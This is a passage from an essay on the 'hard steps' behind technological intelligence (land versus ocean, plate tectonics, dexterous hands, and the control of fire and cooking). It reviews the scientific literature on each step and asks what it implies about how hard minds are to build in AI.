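The calculation is about species with both intelligence and technology, so it cannot show whether ocean species would lack intelligence or technology. Lingam and colleagues give reasons of both kinds for a lower rate in the oceans, and the two kinds have different implications for AI.

Some of the reasons concern building. Fire needs fuel, an oxidizer and a source of heat, and many oceans may lack at least one of them. Hot springs on the sea floor can exceed 400 °C, which is hot enough to melt tin or lead but not copper. Lava from submarine volcanoes starts at well over 1,000 °C and might melt copper if it could be used before it cooled. Builders would also have to gather raw materials from the sea floor under high pressure and push them through water. If these are the real obstacles, the oceans could be full of capable minds that never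 make anything out of metal, and we could infer nothing from the rarity of ocean technology about how hard minds are to design.

Dry land may also favour intelligence, first because air resists movement less than water does. Water is about 800 times as dense as air, and drag is proportional to density, so an animal of the same size and shape needs about 800 times as much power to overcome drag at the same speed in water. Lingam and colleagues suggest that this would keep ocean animals within smaller territories, and that large territories may favour intelligence, though they call the evidence for the second link equivocal. Water also supports an animal's weight, which their argument does not account for, and whales migrate thousands of kilometres.

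Their argument from vision is better. Even in pure water, an animal can see only about 80 metres, less than a thousandth of the distance in clear air. An animal that sees a predator from far off has time to choose between several responses instead of having to react at once. Some biologists have proposed that planning became worthwhile when vertebrates moved onto land, which could have set off an arms race between hunters and prey. Sound partly makes up for the poor visibility in water, since it carries much farther there than light does. Dolphins and octopuses show that complex cognition can evolve in the sea, but they don't show how advanced it can become there.

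If seeing farther did make planning worthwhile, then land helped minds to evolve and counts as a supporting step. Land would then be relevant to the history of intelligence, unlike a shortage of fuel. But it would still be poor evidence that minds are hard to design, because the sea lacked a reward for planning, and engineers can supply one. Lingam and colleagues doubt that observations in the coming decades will show which of their three explanations is right, let alone whether building or thinking was the obstacle.

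### Continents and moving plates

Stern and Gerya (2024) set a stricter condition in *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics*. They argue that a technological species needs oceans, continents and at least 500 million years of plate tectonics, in which a planet's outer shell moves as separate plates and parts of it sink back into the interior. Early life needed the sea for dissolved nutrients, protection from ultraviolet light and support for soft bodies. Later animals needed land, where varied terrain favoured limbs and sharper senses, and where a species could use fire and electricity. Like Lingam and colleagues, Stern and Gerya give reasons about both minds and technology.

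Stern and Gerya think plate tectonics speeds up evolution. Colliding plates raise mountains, and erosion carries phosphorus to the sea, where it feeds photosynthesis. Sediment buries dead organic matter, which leaves more oxygen in the air. Drifting continents also create and destroy habitats and keep the climate changing. Stern and Gerya think 500 million years is needed because evolution is slow. A lineage rarely produces more than one new species per million years, so 500 million to a billion years allows a chain of at most a few hundred species.

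They date the change to modern plate tectonics to between 1 billion and 541 million years ago, the period in which animals appeared. But *Water versus land on temperate rocky planets* (Guimond, Spohn and colleagues, 2025) reports wide acceptance that plate tectonics has operated for at least 2.5 billion years. If so, plate tectonics began well over a billion years before animals appeared, and its start did not set off complex life by itself. The paper also cites evidence of land above the sea by 3.5 billion years ago and concludes that modest areas of land may not require plate tectonics.

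Stern and Gerya begin their estimate of how rare the right conditions are with water. They calculate that the Earth would still be suitable with between 0.3 and 1.2 times its present ocean. With less water, the ridges where new sea floor forms would no longer be mostly submerged, and the sea floor would not take up the water that helps it sink. With more, the sea would cover nearly all the continents. They also cite a model that puts the upper limit at two to three times the present ocean, but consider it too generous. Water may make up anything from almost none to more than half of a planet's mass when it forms. Comparing this range with their own limits for the Earth, they conclude that between 0.016 and 1.1 percent of planets have a suitable amount.

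This comparison treats every amount of water as equally likely, which makes almost all planets extremely wet. Suppose instead that each tenfold range is equally likely, so that a planet is as likely to have between 0.01 and 0.1 percent water as between 0.1 and 1 percent. About a fifth of Earth-sized planets would then qualify, given Stern and Gerya's range of 0.008 to 3.8 percent of the planet's mass for water delivered from the outer part of a planetary system. Simulations by the planetary scientists Kimura and Ikoma, for planets around small, cool stars, give 0.06 to 0.22 percent, which provides some independent support for Stern and Gerya's low figure. But Lingam and colleagues cite the same simulations for their much looser limit of 10 percent.

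Stern and Gerya start from an estimate that only a third of stars have the right composition for planets with sinking plates. They halve it because about half of rocky planets are probably too small for plate tectonics, which gives at most 17 percent. Multiplying this by the figure for water leaves fewer than 1 planet in 500 at the optimistic end and fewer than 1 in 30,000 at the pessimistic end. Gerya (2025) says in *Human civilization must survive on geological times why and how* that ours may be the only technological civilization in the Milky Way.

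Stern and Gerya then use this product in place of the Drake equation's fraction of planets with life that evolve intelligent life and civilizations. In effect, they assume that both will arise wherever the geology is right, so their result cannot be used to estimate how often minds evolve. If they are right about the geology, though, it could explain much of the rarity of civilizations without assuming that minds are rare.

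### How unusual is the Earth's balance of land and sea?

A different approach is to model how a planet's surface changes over time. Guimond and colleagues describe a model by Höning and Spohn in which water moves between the surface and the interior while continents grow and wear away. The simulated planets began with the same amount of water but different internal temperatures. After 4.5 billion years, about 80 percent were close to being almost entirely covered by land, and only a few percent were close to Earth's balance of land and ocean. In this model, a planet with a balance like Earth's tends to drift towards one extreme or the other.

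*Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, a review from January 2026, uses the same model to estimate that a few percent of planets have a favourable share of land and water. The review suggests that an Earth-like biosphere may be as rare as 1 in 10⁸, but most of that rarity comes from a separate estimate that the right atmosphere is very rare. It gives no probability for plate tectonics, which it describes as hard to judge.

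The cosmologist Fergus Simpson, however, argued in 2017 that most habitable planets are wetter than the Earth, and that we find ourselves on an unusually dry one because of an observation selection effect. He and the modellers disagree about which extreme is more common, but on both accounts a balance like ours is unusual. *Rocky Planets as Heat Engines*, another review from 2026, calls the coexistence of land and oceans "an extremely limiting condition". It cites Guimond and colleagues for this, but they are more cautious and say there is no definitive answer yet on whether the Earth's balance is a coincidence.

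The balance between land and water may not have to be very precise. In *Dependence of Biological Activity on the Surface Water Fraction of Planets*, Lingam and Loeb (2018) assumed that the chance of each of six major steps in evolution was proportional to the area of land or sea where it could happen. In their model, the overall chance of technological intelligence stays above a tenth of the Earth's as long as water covers roughly 30 to 90 percent of the surface.

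They also found that land and oxygen are connected. Life on land depends on rain, which comes mostly from the oceans, while life in the sea depends on phosphorus, which comes mostly from land. A planet with very little land or very little ocean therefore produces little oxygen. In their model, oxygen builds up on an Earth-sized planet only if water covers between 23 and 88 percent of the surface. Even within that range, oxygen may not reach the 18 percent that fires need. But planets with a good mixture of land and sea are more likely to have breathable air, so multiplying the probabilities of land and oxygen as if they were independent would make technology look rarer than it is.

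### Starting conditions or windows?

Oxygen is the clearest case of an environmental window, at least on Earth. Fires were impossible for about the first nine tenths of the planet's history and have been possible since, perhaps with interruptions.

Land is better described as a try-once condition. It was uncertain whether the planet would have a lasting mixture of land and sea, and that seems to have depended largely on how much water it received and how hot its interior was when it formed. The Earth probably began as a water world, so land also had, in a sense, a window in which to emerge. But if it had emerged by 3.5 billion years ago, the wait for it cannot explain why technology came so late.

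A planet's size and composition may rule out plate tectonics from the start. On a suitable planet, the interior must first cool until the sea floor is dense and strong enough to keep sinking, and the rate of heat loss determines how long that takes.

None of the three conditions is clearly a repeatable hard step. If none is, the timing of our arrival puts no limit on how rare planets with land might be. The conditions also don't explain why technology took so long to appear. Earth has had both dry land and air in which wood burns for most of the past 400 million years, but no animal used them to work metal or do anything like it until humans or their recent ancestors learned to control fire.

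## Hands, and whether they shaped the brain

Besides fire and dry land, metalworking requires a way to gather fuel, hold tools and shape the hot metal, all of which humans do with their hands. E. O. Wilson counted grasping hands among the preconditions of human success. Hands are harder to classify than air or land because they may have affected the brain that controls them. Their implications for AI depend on whether and how they did.

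### What is distinctive about the human hand

Apes such as chimpanzees have long fingers and a short thumb. Humans have short fingers and a long, strong thumb, so they can press the pads of the thumb and fingers hard together in a precision grip. Kivell, Deane and colleagues (2015), in *The hand of Homo naledi*, link this grip to large muscles at the base of the thumb, wrist bones that spread the load of a hard grip, and a joint below the little finger that lets it turn towards the thumb. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, also have a separate muscle for bending the tip of the thumb. The archaeologist Alastair Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, calls this muscle essential for securing hammerstones and stone flakes.

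The length of the human thumb is less unusual. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* concludes that human hand proportions have changed little since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, and that chimpanzees' fingers grew longer. Capuchin monkeys and gelada baboons evolved long thumbs independently.

A dexterous hand also needs a nervous system that can move the fingers separately. In rats and mice, signals from the motor cortex reach the forelimb muscles only through intermediate nerve cells. Humans, apes and some monkeys also have direct connections from the cortex to the nerve cells that drive the hand muscles. *Recent advances in our understanding of the primate corticospinal system* (Lemon, 2019) describes these connections as unique to dexterous primates and probably most advanced in humans. In classic experiments, animals permanently lost the ability to move their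 fingers independently after the whole tract carrying these connections was cut, but they often recovered well if part of it survived.

The hand and its control can evolve separately. Galagos, small primates whose brains probably resemble those of the earliest primates, have grasping hands. But when researchers stimulated the galago cortex, they found few places that moved only the digits. *Movement representations in motor, somatosensory, and posterior parietal cortex* infers that early primates grasped with all their digits and lacked fine control of them.

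Lemon describes an experiment that improved mice's control of their paws without changing the paws themselves. Mice are born with direct connections but lose them soon afterwards. Gu and colleagues bred mutants that kept them into adulthood, and these mice became better at grasping food pellets than ordinary mice. However, direct connections do not fully explain dexterity. *Primate dexterous hand movements are controlled by functionally distinct premotoneuronal systems* cites evidence that the older, indirect pathways also help to control skilled movements in primates.

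Controlling the hand is a cognitive task, although its bones and muscles are not part of the mind. The brain has to work out which muscles to use, when and how hard, and engineers who want a machine with human dexterity have to solve the same problem. But a spinal injury that paralyses someone's hands leaves their reasoning intact, so adults can reason without the use of their hands. It is harder to tell whether human reasoning could have evolved without hands.

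### Which came first?

The fossils and stone tools of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) give a rough order of events.

| Years ago | Find | Hand or tools | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 million | *Orrorin tugenensis* | Broad thumb tip, perhaps suited to fine handling | Unknown |
| 3.3 million | Lomekwi 3, Kenya | Oldest known stone tools | Probably ape-sized |
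| 2.9 million | Nyayanga, Kenya | Oldest known Oldowan tools | Maker uncertain |
| 2.0–1.8 million | Swartkrans, South Africa | Thumb bones suited to an efficient grip | Species uncertain |
| 1.98 million | *Australopithecus sediba* | Very long but slender thumb | Small |
| 1.52 million | *Paranthropus boisei* | Human-like proportions, powerful grip | Small |
| 335,000–241,000 | *Homo naledi* | Strong thumb, human-like wrist, curved fingers | 465–610 ml |

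The Lomekwi tools include sharp flakes more than 10 cm long. *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* points out that the only hominins known from when they were made had brains no bigger than those of living African apes. Some archaeologists dispute the site's age and context. But Oldowan tools, flakes struck from a stone held in the hand, are also older than the larger-brained *Homo erectus*, which appeared around 2 million years ago. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* dates three layers of Oldowan tools at Namorotukunan in Kenya to between 2.75 and 2.44 million years ago.

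The human-like thumb may be older than any of these tools. In *Early Origin for Human-Like Precision Grasping*, Almécija, Moyà-Solà and Alba (2010) suggest that it may have evolved when upright walking freed the hands, rather than in response to stone toolmaking.

However, a long thumb is not necessarily a strong one. In *Biomechanics of the human thumb and the evolution of dexterity* (2021), Karakostis, Haeufle and colleagues modelled a muscle that pulls the thumb across the palm and calculated how much turning force it could exert. Since muscles do not fossilise, they ran the model twice for each early hominin, once with human muscle strength and once with a chimpanzee's. Even with human muscle, the *Australopithecus* species fell between chimpanzees and humans, and with chimpanzee muscle they fell near or among the chimpanzees. The two Swartkrans thumbs produced more turning force in both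 cases, which suggests that an efficient grip appeared about 2 million years ago. But those thumbs could have belonged to early *Homo* or to *Paranthropus*, a separate branch of hominins with huge molars.

So the thumb's proportions and the first stone tools probably came before large brains, while the stronger grip appeared at about the same time as large brains. Later changes are just as hard to put in order. By 1.42 million years ago, a hominin that was probably *Homo erectus* had a bony projection that braces the base of the middle finger. Key suggests that this projection may have made heavy hand-axes usable, or that using hand-axes may have favoured it, and calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. *Impacted Bones*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from similar hand evidence about whether the earlier australopiths (*Australopithecus* and its close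 relatives) could make stone tools much as modern humans do.

### Capable hands with small brains

If good hands were enough to make brains grow, every hominin with good hands should have developed a large brain. Two species suggest otherwise.

The first hand bones that certainly belong to *Paranthropus boisei* were found with its teeth and parts of its skull near Lake Turkana. *New fossils reveal the hand of Paranthropus boisei* (Mongle, Orr and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the species could make and use tools "in some capacity". Its thumb and fingers had human-like proportions, but other parts of the hand resembled a gorilla's and gave it a powerful grip, perhaps for stripping tough plants. Science News' *Fossil hand bones point to tool use outside the Homo lineage* says it could pinch objects between thumb and fingers, though less deftly than early *Homo*, but Scimex's *First known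 hand of ancient human relative discovered* says it may have had no precision pinch grip.

We don't know whether *Paranthropus* made tools. Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini (2026), in *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use*, point out that anatomy can show what a hand could do but not what its owner did with it. *Paranthropus* fossils often lie near stone tools, including at Nyayanga, but archaeologists tend to credit *Homo* whenever the maker is uncertain. Either way, *Paranthropus* lived for nearly 2 million years without developing a brain like later *Homo*'s. This is evidence against the idea that a capable hand is enough to produce one, although we don't know how long *Paranthropus* had such a hand, and its diet may have offered little reward for cleverness.

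*Homo naledi* had a better hand and lived much later. When Karakostis and colleagues modeled its thumb with human muscle strength, it performed as well as a Neanderthal's. Yet its brain was less than half the size of a modern human's. Its curved fingers show that it also climbed. In *Phalangeal cortical bone distribution reveals different dexterous and climbing behaviors*, Syeda, Dunmore and colleagues (2025) studied the thickness of its finger bones and those of *Australopithecus sediba*, and found that the two species combined climbing and handling in different ways. Evidently, a hand can become dexterous while it is still used for climbing.

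*Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) describes human-like features in the species' frontal lobe, in an area that is active during speech and stone toolmaking. *Homo naledi* therefore doesn't show that dexterity is possible without anything special in the brain. Archaeologists have found no tools they can assign to the species, so its hand is again evidence only of capacity. It also lived too late to show whether hands or brains came first among our own ancestors.

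### Thumbs and brains across the primates

The fossils cover only one small group, but Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, studied 95 living and extinct primate species. To judge whether a thumb was long for its hand, they measured the bone in the palm at the base of the thumb and the matching bone of the index finger. Related species are not independent cases, because they resemble each other partly through shared ancestry, so the researchers used regressions that take the family tree into account and repeated them on 100 versions of the tree.

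Species with larger brains had relatively longer thumbs in every version of the analysis. With all measurements on a logarithmic scale, the slope was between 0.11 and 0.13, so for a given finger length, a brain twice as large goes with a thumb bone about 8 or 9 percent longer. The relationship was slightly weaker without the hominins (0.08 to 0.11). Nearly all the hominins had much longer thumbs than predicted from their finger length, but once the model included brain size, only *Australopithecus sediba* still did.

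Thumb length is a crude measure of dexterity, so Baker and colleagues also used a biomechanical estimate of how freely a hand can move a small object between the thumb and index finger. Among 41 species, those with longer thumbs did better on this measure, and so did those with larger brains.

The link does not seem to be specific to tool use. The 28 living species in the sample that have been observed using tools did not have longer thumbs than the rest, whether or not the model included brain size. Handling food may have been more important. In a smaller sample of 49 species, thumb length was related to the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which helps plan and control movement, among many other functions. Thumb length was not related to the size of the cerebellum, which surprised the researchers because the cerebellum also helps control fine movements. They suspect that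 the motor and parietal areas of the neocortex explain the link, but they measured only its total volume and could not tell which areas had grown.

Such a correlation could arise if better hands favoured larger brains, if larger brains made better hands more useful, or if something else favoured both, such as a diet of foods that are hard to extract. Accounting for the family tree makes it much less likely that the pattern reflects a few ancestors who happened to have both traits, but it cannot show which trait drove the other. Baker and colleagues also do not treat brain size as a measure of general intelligence, and some of the extra tissue may just control the fingers. The pattern may not hold outside the primates. Baker and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Iwaniuk, Pellis and Whishaw that found no correlation between brain size and forelimb dexterity in carnivores.

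The thumb and the brain do not seem to have grown together in our own ancestry. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. At a slope of 0.12, a threefold increase in brain size would correspond to a thumb bone about 14 percent longer. But if human hand proportions have changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees, most of the thumb's relative length evolved before the brain grew.

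### What the hand may have done for the mind

The simplest view is that hands were needed only for making things. *Paranthropus boisei* fits this view well, as do crows and dolphins, which are intelligent without hands. A good hand would then be a step needed only for technology, and its rarity would not be evidence of how hard minds are to design. The correlation in primates is harder to explain on this view, unless the additional brain tissue does little besides control the hand.

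Another possibility is that hands made intelligence more useful. An animal gains little from working out how to open a nut if it has no means of opening it. Friedrich Engels argued in 1876 that labour shaped the hand and then, through it, speech and the brain. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn later argued that using tools favoured larger brains. Lingam and colleagues cite both for the view that technology and intelligence are deeply intertwined in humans.

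Key describes this as a loop in which tools brought in better food, the food helped feed a larger brain, and the larger brain could manage more complex tools. Experiments provide some support for the hand's role. Modern people with a stronger precision grip and longer digits use stone flakes more efficiently, so differences between hands could have affected who survived. But nobody has observed the whole loop, and *Paranthropus* suggests that a capable hand is not enough to start it.

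If hands made intelligence useful enough to evolve further, they were a supporting step, like the ability to see far on land, which may have made planning more useful. Clever animals without hands would have gained too little from becoming cleverer, so their failure to reach human-level intelligence would be weak evidence that workable designs for it are rare.

The third view is that manual experience is part of how human thought works. It belongs to embodied cognition, a school which holds that thinking depends on having and using a body. Baker and colleagues are sympathetic and regard the control of movement as continuous with cognition, but they take no position on how handling objects affected other kinds of thinking.

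The most relevant evidence, which Key reviews, comes from people learning to make stone tools. Hecht and colleagues found that this training changed the structure of connections between the parietal and frontal parts of the brain. Other researchers have found that making Acheulean tools, such as hand-axes, activates areas strongly linked to language. It also requires more complex sequences of actions than making Oldowan flakes. Perhaps the brain first evolved the ability to organise hand movements and then used it to organise words. If so, controlling the hand helped shape the mind, and AI engineers would have to find what it contributed or a substitute for it.

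This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Two activities can use the same brain area without either depending on the other, and learning other skills also changes the brain. People born without hands learn to speak, reason and do mathematics, so a child does not need manual experience to develop a human mind. A defender of the embodied view can reply that people born without hands still inherit their brains from ancestors who had them, and learn from people who have them. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim from one about what thinking requires to one about how thinking evolved.

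If the historical claim is right, the hand was a route to a useful design. That would be evidence that AI is difficult only if the design were also very hard to reach by any other route. Engineers can try to build the ability to organise actions directly, or let a machine practise with a gripper or in a simulation. AI systems that have never had hands are a more direct test of whether another route works. Even if practice with objects turned out to be essential, the rarity of the human thumb would not make that practice hard to provide.

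### How rare are good hands?

Grasping organs have evolved many times. An elephant can pick up small objects with its trunk and swat flies with a branch, and octopuses handle objects with boneless arms. Crows and parrots use their bills, often with the help of a foot. But these animals face limits as toolmakers. An elephant has only one trunk, so it cannot grip one stone while striking it with another. A bird needs at least one foot to stand on, which leaves only its bill and the other foot free. An octopus lives underwater, where it cannot use fire.

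Stone tool use has also appeared in several lineages. Proffitt and colleagues describe long-tailed macaques that open shellfish with stones, capuchins that crack nuts on stone anvils, sea otters that break shells, and birds that throw stones at eggs. Capuchins at one site in Brazil have been cracking nuts this way for about 3,000 years, and some appear to choose heavier or lighter hammers according to the hardness of the nut. Macaques of a subspecies not previously known to use tools began to forage with stones when tourists stopped feeding them during the COVID-19 pandemic. These examples are good evidence that evolving an organ capable of simple tool use is not a hard step.

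These animals are weaker evidence about the human hand, because nearly all of them pound or throw, and only hominins are known to have regularly made sharp stone tools. The forceful precision grip may also have had a single origin, since *Homo* and *Paranthropus* could have inherited much of it from a common ancestor. But its parts appeared at different times and in different combinations over several million years, which looks more like a series of modest improvements than one very lucky change. The mutant mice also suggest that no such luck was needed, because a small genetic change was enough to preserve direct control of the forelimb.

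Having free hands may be as important as having dexterous ones. Apes use their hands to walk and climb, and Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers taught to make stone flakes, carried the flakes in his mouth. Walking upright allowed hominins to carry tools and materials over long distances. Birds also walk on two legs, but they have wings instead of hands.

Good hands and a large brain still have to occur in the same animal, and Hanson proposed this coincidence as a possible last hard step. If one lineage in a hundred had each trait and the two were independent, only one in 10,000 would have both. But Baker and colleagues found that the traits are correlated in primates, which makes the combination less surprising. Elephants have a skilled grasping organ and the largest brain of any land animal, so something like this coincidence has happened at least twice, though elephants have never developed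 technology.

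## Fire and cooking

No animal outside the human lineage has ever controlled fire. Fire let people change materials, which eventually led to metalworking, and cooking may have helped to feed a growing brain. These two uses belong to different classes of step, so we need to know roughly when our ancestors gained control of fire and how large their brains already were.

### Using, keeping and making fire

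Archaeologists often call fire use "controlled" whether hominins carried off a burning branch after a lightning strike, kept a fire alive for days, or lit a new one whenever they wanted. In *Identifying and Describing Pattern and Process*, Sandgathe (2017) complains that archaeologists rarely explain which of these they mean.

To show that hominins used fire at all, archaeologists have to rule out natural causes, which is difficult at open-air sites. Sandgathe thinks wildfires have since burned across nearly every open site from the early Stone Age, and a passing fire can burn bones and tools near the surface. A tree that burns down into its roots may leave a reddened patch that looks like a hearth. Burning deep inside a cave is better evidence, although sediment can wash in from outside and organic deposits occasionally ignite by themselves.

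Repeated burning in one small place suggests that people were keeping fires. It doesn't show that they could light them, because lightning could have supplied the flame each time. To find evidence of fire-making, archaeologists look for tools such as pyrite, an iron mineral that sparks when struck against flint. But pyrite falls apart in humid air, so many ancient pieces have probably disintegrated, according to *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*.

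### The main sites

The oldest fairly strong evidence of fire use comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Archaeologists had already found wood ash, burnt bone and heat-damaged stone tools there in a layer about 1 million years old. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reported burnt bones from a deeper layer, between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. The bones came from small mammals that owls had eaten. The researchers tested 32 white and grey bones with infrared spectroscopy, which can detect the mineral changes that occur above about 537 °C. They also shone blue light on the bones, which makes burnt bone glow red through a suitable filter. Both methods identified all 32 as burnt.

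When the bones accumulated, this part of the cave was about 30 metres from the entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach. The researchers conclude that hominins, most likely *Homo erectus*, brought in fire, which burned the owl pellets on the floor. The pellets also warrant some caution, since organic deposits of this kind might ignite by themselves. Stone tools in the same layer, and burning in two layers that formed at different times, make human involvement more likely. The date is less certain than some headlines implied. *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago* (Mehra, 2026) gives the oldest date in the range. The sample's position near the bottom of its layer favours an early date but doesn't establish it.

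Researchers disagree more about Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, an open-air site beside an ancient lake in Israel. Hominins seem to have lit or kept fires in the same spots there about 790,000 years ago, and the burnt remains include nuts. Marin-Monfort and colleagues accept it as the earliest evidence that hominins controlled fire. However, *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the early sites that are "difficult to interpret", and Sandgathe applies the word "unquestionable" only to Israeli caves less than half as old. Other early fires may have gone unnoticed. *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)* (Stepka, Azuri and colleagues, 2022) reports fire at an Israeli site that has no visible signs of it.

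The best early evidence of fire-making is from Barnham in eastern England, where Davis and colleagues excavated a land surface a little over 400,000 years old. They found a patch of reddened sediment about 55 by 30 cm, parts of which had reached more than 750 °C. To see whether a single fire could have produced it, they heated unburnt sediment from the site in a laboratory. Twelve or more heatings of four hours each came closest to reproducing the patch's magnetic minerals, though not exactly. Chemical residues in the patch resembled those from human hearths and did not follow the regional pattern of wildfires. Four heat-shattered hand-axes lay nearby.

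All this shows that people kept fires at Barnham. The claim that they could make fire depends on two small pieces of pyrite. Geologists found no pyrite among more than 121,000 stones from 26 sites in the area, so Davis and colleagues conclude that people carried it in to strike sparks. This is a good argument, but neither piece lay beside the hearth. One was in an area of heated flint about 45 metres away, and the other may have moved from its original position. The next oldest direct evidence, a few dozen Neanderthal hand-axes from France with wear marks from striking pyrite, is only about 50,000 years old.

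| Years ago | Site | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.79–1.07 million | Wonderwerk, South Africa (older layer) | Burnt bones 30 m inside a cave | Wide range of dates |
| 1.6–1.4 million | Koobi Fora and Chesowanja, Kenya | Burnt sediment or clay near stone tools | Wildfire could be the cause |
| 1.5–1.0 million | Swartkrans, South Africa | Burnt bones in a cave | Deposit not in its original place |
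| About 1 million | Wonderwerk (younger layer) | Ash, burnt bone and heated tools together | Source of the fire unknown |
| About 790,000 | Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | Repeated burning in the same spots | Open-air site |
| Just over 400,000 | Barnham, England | Hearth and pyrite | Only two pieces of pyrite |
| 350,000–200,000 | Hayonim, Qesem and Tabun caves, Israel | Long series of fires, with dozens of stacked hearths at Hayonim | Source of the fire unknown |
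| About 50,000 | Neanderthal sites in France | Wear marks from pyrite | Depends on a match with experimental tools |

Fire use probably spread slowly and unevenly. Sandgathe describes much later groups in Europe that lived in caves for substantial periods without always using fire. *Geochemical Evidence for the Control of Fire by Middle Palaeolithic Hominins* describes a dispute over who could make it, in which some researchers have argued that only modern humans could and that Neanderthals had to rely on wildfires. If Davis and colleagues are right about the pyrite at Barnham, people in Europe could make fire long before modern humans arrived there.

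### From heat to larger brains

The anthropologist Richard Wrangham proposes that cooking made the large human brain possible. According to Harvard Magazine's *How cooking made us human*, his central claim is that cooking lets the body get more calories from the same food and use less energy to digest it. Heat loosens the structure of starch and protein, so enzymes can break them down more easily, and it softens tough food, so chewing takes less time. Animals that always ate cooked food could manage with smaller teeth, weaker jaws and a smaller gut. The gut uses a lot of energy, so a smaller one would leave still more for the brain.

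Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, argues for an early date for cooking, relying more on anatomy than on hearths. He points out that, on current evidence, modern humans cannot survive on raw wild food, so our ancestors must have become dependent on fire at some point. Early *Homo* already had small teeth and weak jaws, which would have made a raw diet difficult. The anatomical changes around the later time when evidence of fire becomes common seem to him too small for such an important change in diet. This suggests that cooking began with *Homo erectus*, nearly 2 million years ago.

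There is little evidence for the proposed trade-off between gut size and brain size. The human gut is small for a primate of our size, but Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species and found no tendency for those with larger brains to have smaller guts. Wrangham's hypothesis doesn't depend on this trade-off, though, because the additional energy from cooked food could have been enough to support a larger brain.

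### How long would a raw-food eater have to eat?

The best-known calculation in favour of the hypothesis estimates how many hours a day a primate would have to spend eating raw food to support a brain like ours. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, used the weights of 11 primate species, from marmosets to gorillas, to estimate their daily energy needs, then divided by the hours each species spends feeding. Energy intake per hour rises less than proportionally with weight, and is about 25.4 × M^0.526 kilocalories for a primate that weighs M kilograms.

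The body needs about 70 × M^0.75 kilocalories per day. The brain needs about 6 more for every billion neurons. If H is the number of hours spent feeding and N is the number of neurons in billions, a primate can support its body and brain only if

H × 25.4 × M^0.526 ≥ 70 × M^0.75 + 6N.

A 70 kg person with 86 billion neurons needs about 1,694 kilocalories a day for the body and 516 for the brain. At the formula's intake of 237 kilocalories per hour, this person would have to eat for about 9.3 hours a day.

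Growing larger doesn't solve the problem, because a body's energy needs rise faster with weight than its energy intake does. A primate that eats for 8 hours a day can have at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs no more than about 24 kg. Gorillas already eat for nearly 8 hours a day on average and sometimes for 10. A gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons for its brain to make up 2 percent of its body weight, as ours does. Those neurons would use 733 kilocalories a day, which would take more than two additional hours of eating to supply.

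Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel applied the same formula to extinct hominins. *Australopithecus afarensis*, *Paranthropus boisei* and *Homo habilis* would have needed a little over 7 hours of feeding a day, about as long as living apes. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than 8, and Neanderthals and modern humans more than 9. They concluded that *Homo erectus* probably could not have supported its body and brain on raw food.

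The formula predicts the feeding times of baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans well, but this isn't an independent test, because the researchers used those same feeding times to estimate the intake per hour. A greater problem is that the intake figures come from primates that eat mostly fruit and leaves. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, redid the calculation without assuming that early humans found food at the same rate as other primates. Even after raising the estimate of the body's energy needs by almost half to allow for physical activity, they calculated that a person taking in 500 kilocalories per hour could support a human brain with 5 to 6 hours of foraging a day.

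They justified this higher rate with figures for the Hadza of Tanzania and the Kalahari Bushmen, who collect between 430 and 1,000 kilocalories per hour. But both groups cook and have bows and other tools that *Homo erectus* lacked, so we cannot infer from their rates how much energy an early human could get from raw food. The criticism still shows that the nine-hour figure depends on one uncertain number, and that doubling the intake rate removes most of the difficulty.

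Cornélio and colleagues also tested whether cooking adds energy to meat. They fed mice only raw or only roasted beef for four days. The two groups' weights changed by similar amounts, even though the mice given roasted beef ate slightly more. This contradicts an earlier experiment by Carmody and colleagues, in which mice gained more from meat and tubers when they were cooked. But the new test was short and did not include starchy foods such as tubers, so it does not address much of Wrangham's case.

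### Did brains grow before people cooked?

The dates are a more serious objection. Cornélio and colleagues plotted the largest known brain volume for each hominin species against the earliest date at which it may have lived. Brain size rose fairly steadily over the past 4 million years, and adding the evidence for fire did not explain the trend any better. *Homo ergaster*, the early African form of *Homo erectus*, had a brain of 800 to 880 cubic centimetres, about twice as large as a chimpanzee's. It appeared about 1.9 million years ago, more than a million years before the hearths at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov.

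If the new bones from Wonderwerk are close to 1.79 million years old, fire use is nearly as old as *Homo erectus*. That would narrow the gap between the evidence for fire and Wrangham's date for cooking, but not close it, because Marin-Monfort and colleagues found no evidence of cooking. They think hominins took fire from natural sources and kept it until it went out. Cooking could only have supported a larger brain if hominins cooked regularly, since a brain needs energy every day. As Wrangham could point out, ash and charcoal from so long ago rarely survive, especially in the open, but without them his early date rests almost entirely on teeth and jaws.

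Cooking is more likely to have supported a later stage of brain growth. Davis and colleagues point out that brains approached their modern size between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, and the evidence for fire-making at Barnham falls within that period.

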